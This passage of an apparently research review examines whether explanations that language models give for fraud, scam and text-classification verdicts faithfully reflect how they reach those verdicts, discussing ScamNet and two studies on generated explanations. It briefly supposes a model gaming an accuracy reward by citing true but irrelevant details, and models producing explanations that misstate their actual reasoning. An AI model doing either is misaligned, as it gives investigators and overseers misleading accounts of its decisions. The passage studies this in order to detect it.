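Some indirect evidence suggests that longer reasons affected the labels. When the researchers gave the models a list of known fraud signals and required short answers, training raised F1 to only 0.18 or 0.19. But this setup changed both the instructions and the length of the reasons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

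The researchers propose adding a reward for factual accuracy, which should reduce inventions like the unused email address. A model could still earn that reward by listing true details that had no effect on its verdict. To test for this, researchers could change those details in the order, or replace the reason before the model gives its verdict, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Fine-tuning on reasons written for known labels

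In *SCAMNET*, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8B) to detect fraudulent shopping websites and explain its verdicts. They first trained it on about 19,000 labelled websites. They then wrote four example explanations and had GPT-4 produce more in the same style. They checked and corrected 200 of these by hand, half for fraudulent sites and half for legitimate ones. Finally, they trained the model on those 200 explanations.

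The finished model caught 95.6% of the fraudulent sites in a newer collection and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Three security experts scored its explanations for sites it had labelled correctly. They rated an explanation "good" if all its reasons related to the label and the website's information, and "OK" if most did.

| Type of site | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 0 | 76 | 20 |
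| Legitimate | 4 | 4 | 92 |

For fraudulent sites, 21% of the explanations were good, compared with 92% for legitimate sites. The paper reports an average score of 1.8 out of 2, but the paper's counts give an average of about 1.55 overall and about 1.2 for fraudulent sites. Investigators mostly read explanations of suspected fraud, the weaker group.

The experts judged the reasons' relevance, but Bitaab and colleagues did not test faithfulness. Human correction should make the 200 training reasons more accurate, but it guarantees nothing about new ones. The 200 reasons also describe what GPT-4 and the researchers identified as suspicious. By the second stage, the model had already learned from thousands of labels, perhaps by relying on quite different features. Fine-tuning could therefore teach it to write like an analyst without teaching it to report the features it uses. The procedure that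 blanks out words avoids this problem, although it produces much cruder reasons.

### Reasons that improve accuracy

The second stage of ScamNet's training also improved its labels. The best F1 on the newer websites rose from 0.65 after the first stage to 0.96 after the second. To show that the written reasons caused this gain, the researchers would need a comparison with a model trained on 200 more labels without reasons. Even if the reasons did cause it, the model's explanations may not describe how it reaches its labels.

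Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, added explanations to the inputs of several classifiers for two tasks, judging the relation between two sentences and checking health claims against evidence. Small classifiers trained with generated explanations gained 8 to 19 points of accuracy on the sentence pairs and 4 to 7 on the health claims. The average accuracy of large language models, which received the explanations without further training, fell in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, explanation writer and prompt.

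On the sentence pairs, human explanations helped the small classifiers most, raising accuracy by about 29 points. The people who wrote them had never seen these classifiers and were explaining the correct answer, so they can't have been describing how the classifiers worked. The explanations helped because they contained information about the answer.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness and usefulness of explanations together in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* They put six worked examples in a prompt, with explanations from people, from an outside model, or from the model under test. On a sarcasm task, average accuracy was 59% with no explanations, 56% with the model's own and 81% with those from OpenAI's o3-mini.

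The researchers also scored the models' own explanations with two measures of faithfulness. Compared with a random selection, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by only about one point across six tasks. Choosing the least faithful lowered accuracy by about four points on average, but on the sarcasm task, choosing the least faithful by one measure raised it by 11 points. The two measures gave different results for about half of the explanations, partly because one of them counted only the top quarter as faithful.

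The study's design limits what these results show about faithfulness. The researchers chose examples that the model had originally got wrong and asked it to explain the correct answer, so many of its "own" explanations justified an answer it had not given. The researchers also tried the explanations the model had written for its wrong answers, which were less useful on average.

If a fraud model marks a genuine parcel notice as a scam because the notice contains a web address, a faithful reason would mention the address. Adding that reason to a prompt as a worked example could lead another model to make the same mistake, but a reviewer could see from it exactly what had gone wrong.
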